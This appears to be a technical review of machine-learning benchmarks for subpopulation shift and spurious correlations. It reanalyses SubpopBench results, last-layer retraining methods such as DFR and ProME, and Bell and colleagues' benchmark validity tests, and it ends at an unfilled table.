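The main conclusion of SubpopBench (Yang et al., 2023) is that existing methods beat ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance, barely beat it under attribute imbalance, and do not beat it under attribute generalization. This conclusion applies to training without group labels, mostly with ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, which are both now old.

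The table below sorts their published scores by each dataset's main type of shift, with three datasets per type. It compares the worst-group accuracy of 16 methods with that of ERM, in percentage points.

| Main type | Methods above ERM | Average difference from ERM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 14 of 16 | +3.7 | DFR, +11.8 |
| Attribute imbalance | 5 of 16 | −2.8 | CRT, +1.0 |
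| Class imbalance | 10 of 16 | +7.6 | CRT, +15.9 |
| Attribute generalization | 4 of 16 | −1.2 | ReWeightCRT, +1.5 |

LfF and LDAM account for more than half of the shortfall under attribute imbalance. Without them, the average difference is −1.5 points. Under class imbalance, ten methods beat ERM. Nine of them correct for class sizes in some way, and the tenth is JTT.

### Where DFR's gain comes from

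DFR has the highest average over all twelve datasets, 66.2% against 59.9% for ERM. Its lead of 6.3 points varies greatly from one dataset to the next:

| Main type | DFR minus ERM on each dataset | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Waterbirds +19.9, CelebA +16.1, MetaShift −0.7 | +11.8 |
| Attribute imbalance | CivilComments +1.2, MIMIC-CXR −1.5, MultiNLI −2.6 | −1.0 |
| Class imbalance | CheXpert +34.1, CXRMultisite +10.7, MIMICNotes −0.2 | +14.9 |
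| Attribute generalization | NICO++ +3.0, Living17 −1.4, ImageNetBG −2.4 | −0.3 |

For spurious correlation, for example, DFR's mean gain over ERM is (19.9 + 16.1 − 0.7)/3 = 11.8 points. CheXpert, Waterbirds and CelebA account for 92% of DFR's total gain. On the other nine datasets, DFR beats ERM by an average of 0.7 points.

Random variation between training runs could easily produce the two small losses. If the published error bars are standard errors, the mean has a standard error of about 0.9 points for attribute imbalance and 2.0 for attribute generalization. The two large gains have standard errors of 1.6 and 1.2, so random variation does not explain them.

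But those errors reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same datasets. Someone with a new dataset needs to know how much the gain varies between datasets, and three datasets are too few to estimate that well. If the three spurious correlation datasets were a random sample of such problems, a 95% confidence interval for the average gain would run from about −15 to +39 points. Under the same assumption, the interval for class imbalance would run from −29 to +58 points.

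The ERM baselines are also unstable. Yang and colleagues again trained a ResNet-50 on CheXpert without group labels in their separate comparison of pretrained networks. DFR scored 75.4%, almost the same as its 75.8% in the main results, but ERM scored 59.2% instead of 41.7%. With those figures, DFR's gain on CheXpert is 16.2 points instead of 34.1, and its mean gain for class imbalance falls from 14.9 to 8.9. On CivilComments, DFR beats ERM by 1.2 points in the main results but trails it by 3.2 in the comparison of pretrained networks.

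Two of the class imbalance results, ERM's 80.4% on MIMICNotes and 50.1% on CXRMultisite, may not be worst-group accuracies. They are close to the summary entries for the setting where group labels are available, and those entries are far higher than the worst-group accuracies in the detailed results. If the results here have the same mismatch, DFR's −0.2 on MIMICNotes could hide a large gain in worst-group accuracy.

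### Class imbalance as an alternative explanation

Methods without group labels can balance only classes, so it helps to sort the same twelve datasets by class balance instead of by main type. Six have clearly unequal classes: Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and the three class imbalance datasets. The other six have a normalized label entropy of at least 0.97.

| Datasets | DFR | CRT | Group DRO | ReWeight |
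|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +11.8 | +6.7 | +5.2 | +5.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | −1.0 | +1.0 | −1.7 | −2.6 |
| Class imbalance | +14.9 | +15.9 | +15.1 | +15.6 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.3 | −3.3 |
| **Six with unequal classes** | +13.6 | +11.9 | +9.7 | +9.6 |
| **Six with nearly equal classes** | −0.9 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −2.1 |

None of these four methods gains more than half a point on average when the classes are nearly equal. Class balance also accounts for some of the differences within each type of shift. Among the attribute imbalance datasets, CRT gains 4.6 points on CivilComments but loses up to a point on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, which have more equal classes. It gains 7.2 points on Waterbirds and 12.0 on CelebA but only 1.0 on MetaShift. MetaShift has both more equal classes and a weak correlation, so either could explain the small gain.

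Balancing classes can help a rare group as a side effect. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training set and about 6% of its blond people. If the blond and non-blond classes each get half of the total weight, blond men get about 3% of it, more than three times their original share. If the classes were already equal in size, balancing them would not change any group's weight.

SubpopBench's main comparison therefore provides little evidence that methods can correct a spurious correlation without group labels when there is no class imbalance. A dataset with equally sized classes and a strong shortcut would be a better test. With group labels, methods can improve on ERM even when the classes are equal. On MultiNLI, which has equal classes, Group DRO beats ERM by about 9 points when group labels are available but trails it by 2.3 points when they are not.

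The results for attribute generalization have the same limitation. ImageNetBG and Living17 have classes of equal size and no attribute labels, so many of the methods have nothing to balance. Their failure on these datasets was predictable, and it doesn't show how well a method designed for unfamiliar backgrounds or subclasses would do.

### Balancing the features and the classifier separately

DFR and CRT rest on the idea that ERM already learns the core features and that only the last layer misuses them. Yang and colleagues tested this by dividing each network into a feature extractor and a classifier. They trained each part in three ways: as in ordinary ERM, on samples drawn equally from every group, or with weights inversely proportional to group size. Where attribute labels were missing, the classes served as groups. They then averaged the changes relative to ERM over the datasets of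 each type:

| Main type | Balancing the features | Balancing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, balancing the classifier helps considerably and balancing the features adds nothing, which supports the idea behind DFR and CRT. Balanced features do help under attribute imbalance, and neither change helps under attribute generalization, so Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM features are good enough only for certain shifts.

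The evidence on attribute imbalance is weak. The 1.1-point gain is an average over three datasets, and ERM's score on one of them, MultiNLI, has an error of 2.3 points, which alone contributes about 0.8 points of error to the average.

Under attribute generalization, the experiment cannot show whether the features or the classifier is at fault, because reweighting the training data for either one cannot make up for a missing group. Pretraining the features on more data may help. ERM scored higher on NICO++ with larger pretraining datasets, but the test groups are so small that this gain is uncertain. DFR, which refits only the classifier, did not reliably help on NICO++. Across 11 pretrained networks, it beat ERM three times, tied twice and lost six times.

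Features can also matter under spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, DFR's score ranged from 77.4% to 90.0% across the same 11 networks, although every run refitted the last layer in the same way. The −0.3 in the table therefore means that balancing the data hardly improved the features, which leaves open how much the score would gain from better ones.

Reweighting can also aim for something other than equal group sizes. Pan and colleagues calculate which change in the group shares would raise accuracy fastest from a given starting point, using estimates of how easily a classifier can separate the labels and the attribute values. For many starting mixes, this change differs from a move towards equal shares. They suggest using it instead of balancing the groups when resampling data or refitting the last layer, so other forms of reweighting may still help where exact balancing fails.

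### What refitting the last layer adds

DFR's result on Waterbirds is the largest gain under spurious correlation, so it matters whether the method or the validation data produced it. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied refitting the last layer on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. They first suspected that refitting helps because each class's features shrink towards a single point on the training data but not on new data. Their experiments did not support this.

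Hill and colleagues found that refitting did much better than ERM when the held-out data had more balanced groups than the training data, but no better when the group balance was the same. Waterbirds is the only one of their four datasets whose held-out data have a different distribution from the training data, which supports the suspicion that its balanced validation set inflates DFR's score. They also attribute the success of class-balanced refitting mainly to the way it indirectly balances groups.

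Balance is only part of the explanation. In their work on the method ProME, Wang and colleagues kept the features fixed and fitted a group-balanced last layer on either training or validation images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images. Both versions gave the groups equal weight, so balance can't explain the 18.7-point difference. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, which the network had already trained on, while the validation set has more, all of them new to the network. On CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 images, the difference was only 1.8 points.

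CRT refits on training images, so its gain of 6.7 points is a more conservative estimate of how much refitting helps against spurious correlations without extra images from the rare groups.

### ProME and the case for better features

ProME, from 2026, tries to improve the features as well as the last layer. It needs group labels for the validation data but not for the training data:

1. Train a network with ERM for a few passes and represent each class by the average of its features, called a *prototype*.
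2. Measure how much closer each training example is to its own class's prototype than to the other one, and split the training set at the median.
3. Continue training with penalties that discourage the network from treating the two halves differently.
4. Save several versions of the network, refit the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data, and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on those data.

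The second step assumes that examples with a misleading attribute, such as waterbirds on land, lie far from their own prototype. The fourth step avoids discarding a network that has good features but a poor last layer.

Wang and colleagues report that ProME reaches worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, compared with 92.9%, 88.3% and 70.1% for DFR. They took the baseline scores from earlier papers with different protocols. Most of ProME's advantage over DFR comes from CivilComments, where the groups may not match. According to Hill and colleagues, the papers that introduced DFR merged all identities into one attribute, while ProME's score covers 16 combinations of identity and label.

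ProME's own controlled tests suggest that its changes to the features matter little once it refits the last layer. On Waterbirds, four variants of the first three steps gave these results:

| Variant | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| ProME's usual split | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss instead of prototypes | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| No penalty between the halves | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Split based on a separate, frozen network | 69.0% | 90.6% |

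The spread shrank from 12.2 points to 1.3, and the version without the penalty did as well as the full method. On CivilComments, the spread shrank from 10.0 points to 0.3. These results agree with SubpopBench's finding for spurious correlation. They fit less well with the claim that attribute imbalance calls for better features, although class imbalance in CivilComments may again explain the mismatch.

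To, Wilson and colleagues (2025) challenge that claim more directly in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*. They freeze ERM features and replace the last layer with many small classifiers, each with its own prototype for every class. A penalty pushes prototypes of the same class apart, and each classifier trains on a different class-balanced sample of validation data. Even without group labels, one "landbird" prototype might then represent landbirds on land and another landbirds on water. The final prediction averages the classifiers' probabilities.

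To and colleagues report that this often beats earlier methods on nine SubpopBench datasets, including some that test attribute imbalance and attribute generalization. If the gains hold up, the frozen features contained useful information that a single linear layer did not use. Part of the problem that Yang and colleagues attributed to the features would then come from the classifier.

### When a spurious correlation can be removed

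Even for spurious correlation, where methods seem to do well, success on Waterbirds and CelebA may not carry over to harder cases. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods that compare several training environments. In the paper's model, one part of the input predicts the label in the same way in every environment, while the other part's relation to the label varies.

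The most important quantity is γ, which measures how much the average spurious features differ between environments when the stable part of the input is the same. In the paper's main model, no amount of data can reveal which part is stable if the environments do not differ in this way. For example, if the link between scanner and diagnosis is exactly the same in two hospitals, comparing them cannot show that the scanner is a shortcut.

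When the environments do differ, the number of examples needed from each one is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the input, k is the number in its stable part, and E is the number of environments. Doubling γ cuts the requirement to a quarter. Doubling E halves the number needed *per environment*, so the total stays the same.

This formula assumes that the environments expose every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments when k of the d dimensions are stable. The paper's synthetic tests usually have 20 dimensions, 4 of them stable, but only four environments. That setting would need at least 17, so these tests illustrate the idea without meeting the theorem's conditions.

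Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search could find the stable feature from a moderate amount of data, but no efficient algorithm could do so from a similar amount. The proof assumes that a related problem, finding a few useful features hidden among many, is computationally hard. Known hard problems motivate this assumption but do not prove it. In the synthetic tests, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

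The result covers the worst case, but Zhou and colleagues also describe conditions under which efficient methods work. They expect ColoredMNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds to approximately meet one of these conditions, because each has a simple shortcut whose association with the label changes strongly between environments. High scores on these datasets are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle subtler shortcuts.

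Their tests on real photographs are weaker evidence for the role of diversity. The table gives worst-group accuracy in what they call low- and high-diversity settings.

| Dataset and setting | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, low | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds, high | 84% | 86% | 87% |
| CelebA, low | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA, high | 89% | 90% | 91% |

The high setting reduced the bias shared by all environments from 0.9 to 0. ERM ignores the environments, so its 16-point gain on Waterbirds must come from the weaker shortcut rather than from comparing more varied environments. The other two methods' advantage over ERM shrank. ColoredMNIST is a better test because its settings varied the difference between environments. IRM's lead over ERM there was 7 points in the low setting and 8 in the high one.

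### Which shifts newer work tests

Most of this newer work covers only some types of shift, so it cannot show whether SubpopBench's pattern still holds. The table groups this work's datasets by their main type of shift in SubpopBench and adds ColoredMNIST under spurious correlation.

| Work | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
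| Hill and colleagues | Waterbirds, CelebA | CivilComments, MultiNLI | – | – |
| To and colleagues | Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift | CivilComments, MultiNLI | CheXpert | ImageNetBG, Living17, NICO++ |
| Zhou and colleagues | Waterbirds, CelebA, ColoredMNIST | – | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Waterbirds, CelebA, ColoredMNIST | CivilComments | – | – |

The three real datasets used to test ProME all have unequal classes, and every group in them has training examples. ProME's high average therefore doesn't show whether it helps when groups are missing from training, or when some attribute values are rare in otherwise balanced data.

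*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses none of SubpopBench's datasets. It compares its method with 30 others on tabular data about income, banking, online shopping and taxi trips, and it defines four groups for each attribute by combining the attribute with the label. Three of its tests move a model between US states. The relation between the inputs and income may differ from state to state, and that kind of shift would fall outside the four types.

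To and colleagues are the only ones to cover all four types of shift, but they leave out MIMIC-CXR, the dataset closest to pure attribute imbalance. Their evidence on attribute imbalance comes from CivilComments, which has unequal classes, and MultiNLI, where negation is a misleading clue.

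## Whether benchmarks agree on the ranking of methods

A method's high score on one dataset is useful to people with other data only if it predicts how the method will do on their data. Bell and colleagues checked this using the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues published for SubpopBench. For each pair of datasets, they calculated the correlation r between the methods' scores. A value of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising line, −1 means a falling line, and 0 means no linear relation.

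In one study, methods' results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, although both are standard tests of spurious correlation. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second-worst on NICO++.

Bell and colleagues rule out the explanation that the methods had all reached the highest possible score on one of the datasets. The average score was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but the standard deviation across methods was about 6 points on both. They also report similar disagreement in WILDS, but that suite's original results cover only four methods. With four methods, unrelated scores give a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about half the time.

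### How much depends on single methods

SubpopBench's published results with group labels cover only 19 methods. The table shows r for five pairs of datasets with all 19 methods, without MMD, and without DFR.

| Pair of datasets | All 19 methods | Without MMD | Without DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| CelebA and MetaShift | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Waterbirds and MetaShift | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
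| CelebA and CivilComments | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | −0.15 | −0.18 | 0.18 |

Much of the difference between the Waterbirds and CelebA rankings comes from MMD, which has the fifth-highest score on Waterbirds (83.9%) and by far the lowest on CelebA (24.4%). The rankings of the other 18 methods are fairly similar on the two benchmarks.

The correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ scores is weakly negative across all 19 methods (r = −0.15), but it becomes positive (0.18) when DFR is removed. Also removing ReWeightCRT, the only method that scores below DFR on NICO++, raises it to 0.33. If the methods were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for all 19 would run from about −0.57 to 0.33. These results show that Waterbirds scores are a poor guide to NICO++ scores, but not that methods which do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

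The highest correlation in the first column is between CelebA and CivilComments. One contains photos and the other internet comments, and Yang and colleagues assign them to different main types of shift. But both have clearly unequal classes, so methods that correct for class imbalance can do well on both. The correlations are lower among the three datasets whose main type is spurious correlation, at about 0.4 for each pair. So method rankings on two datasets with the same main type aren't necessarily more similar than rankings on two datasets with different types.

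### DFR with and without group labels

Bell and colleagues took their headline example from the setting in which group labels are available for both training and validation data. In the setting without any group labels, DFR is the best method on *both* datasets:

| Group labels | DFR on Waterbirds | DFR on NICO++ | r between the datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 91.0%, 1st of 19 | 23.7%, 18th of 19 | −0.15 |
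| Not available | 89.0%, 1st of 17 | 38.0%, 1st of 17 | 0.39 |

The positive correlation in the second row is no more reliable than the negative one in the first, because it falls from 0.39 to −0.12 without DFR. DFR's first place on NICO++ is also uncertain, because it leads BSoftmax by 2.4 points and its published error is 3.8.

The low score with group labels is less likely to be due to chance. DFR's average accuracy over all the NICO++ test images was 75.6%, compared with 84.5% for ERM, so the problem extended beyond a few photos in one small group. Yang and colleagues also ran DFR on NICO++ with 11 different pretrained networks. Its worst-group accuracy was lower with group labels than without them for ten of the networks, and the same for the other.

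Attribute labels made DFR worse on NICO++, and the size of the groups may explain why. With these labels, DFR has to balance 360 groups, none of which has more than 25 validation images. If it cut every group to the size of the smallest, and the smallest contained five images, it would have only 1,800 images to train a layer with more than 120,000 weights. Without attribute labels, it would balance the 60 classes instead and could keep many more of the 8,726 validation images. Waterbirds has only four groups, so balancing them discards far fewer images.

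This explanation is untested, but DFR's rank on NICO++ depends on which labels it receives, and it does badly in only one of the two settings in the table. A ranking therefore applies to a combination of dataset and test procedure.

### The best method changes between experiments

Bell and colleagues also trained their own models, using SubpopBench's code and searching the same number of settings per method. Group labels were again available throughout. The main difference was that they selected models by worst-group accuracy on the validation data, while Yang and colleagues used the test data in this case. The next table shows the best method in each experiment.

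| Dataset | Yang and colleagues | Bell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | DFR, 91.0% | LISA, 87.0% |
| CelebA | DFR, 90.4% | DFR, 87.8% |
| CivilComments | LISA, 73.7% | Group DRO, 72.5% |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO, 76.0% | Group DRO, 75.6% |
| MetaShift | MMD, 85.9% | ReSample, 80.0% |
| ImageNetBG | Mixup, 82.4% | CRT, 78.2% |
| NICO++ | CRT, 43.3% | Focal, 37.8% |

The two experiments agree on the best method for only two of the seven datasets. DFR is not the best method on Waterbirds in the second experiment, so half of the main example does not hold when the team that reported it trains its own models.

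The most striking change is on NICO++, where Focal, which gives more weight to examples that are difficult for the model, is the best method in one experiment and ties for fourth-lowest of 19 in the other. Bell and colleagues report a score of 37.78% for Focal, which three runs at 40%, 40% and 33.33% would produce. ReSample's 35.56% matches one run at 40% and two at 33.33%. If those were the actual runs, a different result in one of them would have erased Focal's lead. Such scores probably come from test groups of only a few photos, as the earlier analysis of NICO++ suggested.

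Random error of this kind also lowers the correlation between datasets. In SubpopBench's results with group labels, all but the three lowest NICO++ scores lie between 36.7% and 43.3%, and some have errors of more than 2 points. Even if exactly the same methods did well on another dataset, its scores could not fully match an order that is partly random. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks would therefore also appear between two runs of the same benchmark. Repeating each benchmark several times and correlating its runs with each other would show how much.

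### Three requirements for a benchmark

To explain the disagreement, Bell and colleagues ask whether each benchmark measures what people use it for. A benchmark for spurious correlations should first reveal the problem, a requirement they call *ERM failure*. To check this, they train a model with ERM and calculate the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups. If this is close to zero, the model is about equally accurate on every group, so a better method has no distinct worst group to improve.

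A benchmark should also give different methods different scores, or people cannot use it to choose between them. Bell and colleagues call this *discriminative power* and measure it by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.

Their remaining requirement, *convergent validity*, is that a benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that test something similar. They judge similarity by K, their measure of difficulty due to spurious correlation. For each benchmark, they plot its correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in K. The line should slope downwards, and they use its steepness as the score. Waterbirds scores 0.41, so its correlation with another benchmark tends to be 0.41 lower for each unit of difference in K.

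The table shows most of Bell and colleagues' results. They made two datasets, Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants, to check their method.

| Benchmark | ERM's spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
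| Colored MNIST | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants lack only convergent validity. It is reassuring that Animals vs. Plants fails on convergent validity, because networks can hardly detect the continent that serves as its attribute. Its results still differ between groups and between methods, so tests for those differences alone would not have shown that it is a poor benchmark for spurious correlations.

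### How reliable the verdicts are

ImageNetBG fails partly because SubpopBench uses the dataset's nine classes as groups, and differences between classes cannot show whether a model fails on unfamiliar backgrounds. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that ERM failure and discriminative power depend on well-defined groups.

The figure of 0.7 also conflicts with SubpopBench's results, where ERM's accuracy on ImageNetBG is 88.4% on average and 81.0% on the worst class. The nine classes are equally common in the test set, so this gap of 7.4 points implies a standard deviation across classes of at least 2.6. The differences between classes are therefore not close to zero, though they may still be smaller than the differences between groups on other benchmarks.

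Discriminative power has no stated cutoff. MetaShift passes with a spread of 3.0 points, and ImageNetBG fails with 2.2. Bell and colleagues warn that outliers can affect a standard deviation, and MetaShift seems to be an example. In SubpopBench's results with group labels, the spread on MetaShift is 2.9 points and the spread on ImageNetBG is 1.6. LfF does much worse on MetaShift than any other method, and without LfF both spreads are about 1.5, so by this measure MetaShift separates the remaining methods no better than ImageNetBG does.

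A low spread could also mean that the benchmark is good but every method fails on it equally. Bell and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter in practice, because ERM is one of the methods and must already have failed on some group.

The verdict on MultiNLI is less certain than it looks because its slope must include comparisons with image datasets, and K, as noted earlier, is not comparable between text and images. A slope needs at least two points, and only one other benchmark in the table contains text. The same problem affects the passing score of CivilComments.

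Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest agreement score, but they differ only in their backgrounds, so their similar rankings of methods are unsurprising. This pair adds a point with high agreement and no difference in K, which makes both slopes steeper. Comparing Waterbirds with independently collected datasets would be a stricter test of it.

The larger problem is that convergent validity relies on K, which, as explained earlier, can be high because of class imbalance alone. CheXpert passes all three tests as a benchmark for spurious correlations, although its attributes are almost unrelated to its labels. Among the seven SubpopBench datasets in the table, the four with clearly unequal classes have convergent validity scores of at least 0.30, and the three with nearly equal classes have scores of 0.15 or less. Shared class imbalance could produce this pattern, because it would raise K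 and favour the same methods on each dataset. But class imbalance is not a complete explanation, since Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes as Waterbirds and still fails.

Bell and colleagues distinguish meeting a requirement from passing their current test for it, and recommend considering several kinds of evidence together. The requirements are sensible, but the evidence that a particular dataset meets or fails them is weaker, especially for convergent validity.

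### Methods that did well on most benchmarks

Some methods still did well on most benchmarks. Bell and colleagues compared 22 methods by median worst-group accuracy and *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of a method's scores. CRT, ReWeight, ReSample and Group DRO had high medians and small ranges. For many methods with small ranges, K explained a large share of the remaining variation, so their scores still depended on the benchmark.

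All four methods can correct for class imbalance, which may partly explain their consistency. Group labels were available throughout, so the result doesn't show that Group DRO or reweighting is equally reliable without them.

The interquartile range also leaves out the lowest quarter of the scores. With about ten datasets, a method could fail badly on one or two and still look stable. Someone choosing one method for an unfamiliar dataset might care more about those failures than about the median.

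Which method has the highest average depends on which benchmarks are included. Group DRO ranks first over all the benchmarks, but ReSample ranks first when Bell and colleagues exclude the benchmarks that failed their tests.

### When relying on the shortcut raises the score

Benchmarks disagree about which method comes first, but a more basic problem is that a test set can give higher scores to models that rely *more* on a spurious correlation. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this affects many popular benchmarks. They start from *accuracy on the line*, a pattern in which models that are more accurate on data like the training set are usually also more accurate on the shifted test set. On many benchmarks, ERM also has the highest accuracy on the shifted data. Both results would be unexpected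 if the shift made shortcuts harmful.

The blurred bird photos from earlier show how this can happen. Suppose all the photos are blurred, so a model that looks only at the bird is right two-thirds of the time, whatever the background. A second model looks only at the background, and a third uses the bird for a random half of the photos and the background for the rest. The table shows each model's accuracy when the background matches the bird in 95%, 80% or 50% of the photos.

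| Model | Like the training data: 95% match | Mild shift: 80% match | Strong shift: 50% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Half and half | 81% | 73% | 58% |
| Background only | 95% | 80% | 50% |

The correlation is weaker in the second test set than in training, but the background is still a better clue than the blurred bird. The model that relies most on the background gets the highest score, and the accuracies lie on a rising line. The order reverses only when fewer than two-thirds of the backgrounds match. A benchmark can therefore contain a real change in a spurious correlation and still give higher scores to the models that depend on it.

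Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. They find that most leading datasets still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They also list the few suitable datasets and recommend looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticizes the field's tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

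Their argument suggests a second explanation for the earlier finding that ERM often matches specialized methods on suites such as DomainBed. The methods may not work, or the test may not have penalized the problem they were designed to solve. Most of DomainBed tests performance in new environments, and a dataset can still be useful for that even if it is unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

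A rising line is not conclusive evidence against a dataset, because the result also depends on which models are compared. In the bird example, the models differ only in how much they use the background. If they all used it equally but differed in how well they recognized birds, the better ones would score higher on every test set, including the one with 50% matches. The line would then rise even though the dataset could expose a shortcut.

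Worst-group accuracy partly avoids this problem. Even if the background matched the bird in 80% of images, the background-only model would score 0% on its worst group and the bird-only model would score 67%. But worst-group accuracy can't be computed without background labels, and average accuracy alone doesn't reveal the background-only model's failure.

### Failures hidden inside a test set

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study this second case in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Many people interpret accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. The paper shows that the pattern can come from combining very different test examples into one score.

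Splitting the test set with 80% matches makes the effect visible:

| Model | Matching background (80% of photos) | Other background (20% of photos) | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Half and half | 83% | 33% | 73% |
| Background only | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Models with higher overall accuracy do worse on a fifth of the photos, but their combined scores are still higher because they do better on the other four fifths.

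Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched widely used benchmarks with OODSelect, a gradient-based method that does not require knowing the groups in advance. They found subsets in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do not tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. They describe these subsets as semantically coherent, meaning that the examples in each have something recognizable in common.

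That coherence matters because a search for examples that good models get wrong can also find mislabeled test examples. If a photo of a landbird has the label "waterbird", an accurate model will tend to get it "wrong" more often than a poor one, even without any spurious correlation. A search over thousands of examples can also pick out accidental patterns among the models it uses. Checking whether the same subset causes trouble for models not used in the search would help rule out accidental patterns, but not wrong labels, which would count against any accurate model.

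The first paper implies that a dataset with a rising line may, as a whole, be a poor test of spurious correlations, while the second implies that part of the dataset may still be a useful test, which the overall score hides. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how methods rank, even with the same trained models, if one reports results on the full test set and the other on a difficult part of it.

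### Rankings when data are scarce

Most of these comparisons also assume enough examples of the rare groups to tune each method. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, drops that assumption. Some researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for models that depend on shortcuts, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

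Delzer and Bender used synthetic and real images, with very little training and validation data and an extremely strong spurious correlation. They made two versions of each dataset, with the misleading feature distributed symmetrically across the classes in one and asymmetrically in the other. The validation data had the same spurious correlation as the training data, which is probably not true of Waterbirds.

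They compared five methods:

| Method | How it tries to remove the shortcut | Needs group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high loss | Yes |
| DFR | Refits the last layer on group-balanced data | Yes |
| P-ClArC | Removes the direction linked to the shortcut from the network's features | Yes |
| RR-ClArC | Penalizes the network for being sensitive to the shortcut | Yes |
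| CFKD | Adds altered images to the training data to break the correlation | No |

The last three use techniques from explainable AI for identifying what a model bases its decisions on. CFKD (Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation) makes small changes to an image to reverse the model's prediction, then uses the results to extend the training data.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved performance most consistently. This doesn't reverse the ranking in SubpopBench, where DFR has the highest average without group labels, because SubpopBench includes none of the three explanation-based methods. To make the methods comparable, Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to an already biased model. People usually use it from the start of training, so the result may understate how well it can perform.

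An independent replication would also be useful because Bender led the 2023 work that introduced CFKD, the method that came out best. CFKD's advantage is still plausible in this setting, because it can create new examples while DFR can only reuse the few that exist.

Delzer and Bender ran each test of the methods that need group labels twice, once with the correct labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy maps the image regions that influenced each prediction and groups images with similar maps. It had difficulty with complex features and very small groups, so these methods were hard to use in the cases where people need them.

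They also found that choosing a model and its settings was unreliable when the validation data had too few minority examples. For example, suppose a validation set has five images from the rare group, and two versions of a model have true accuracies of 60% and 80% on that group. If their errors are independent, the better version will get more of the five right only about 64% of the time. The two will tie about 21% of the time, and the worse version will score higher about 14% of the time. With dozens of settings to compare, the highest validation score may reflect luck more than accuracy, so a method that needs careful tuning can fall in the ranking even if its best version is excellent.

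## Choosing a method for a new dataset

No method wins on every benchmark, so someone with a new dataset needs a way to turn published scores into a choice. Bell and colleagues tested three rules:

1. Take the method with the highest average over all benchmarks, which is Group DRO.
2. Average only over the benchmarks that passed their validity tests, which gives ReSample.
3. Calculate K for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and take the method that did best there.

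The third rule requires training two models, one with ERM and one with reweighting, before choosing a method. All three rules assume that group labels are available.

### How much the three rules differ

To test the rules, Bell and colleagues treated one dataset at a time as the new one. They also added Dollar Street, a set of photos of household objects, grouped by region of the world. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

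| Test dataset | Group DRO (all benchmarks) | ReSample (valid benchmarks) | Closest benchmark and its best method | Accuracy of that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
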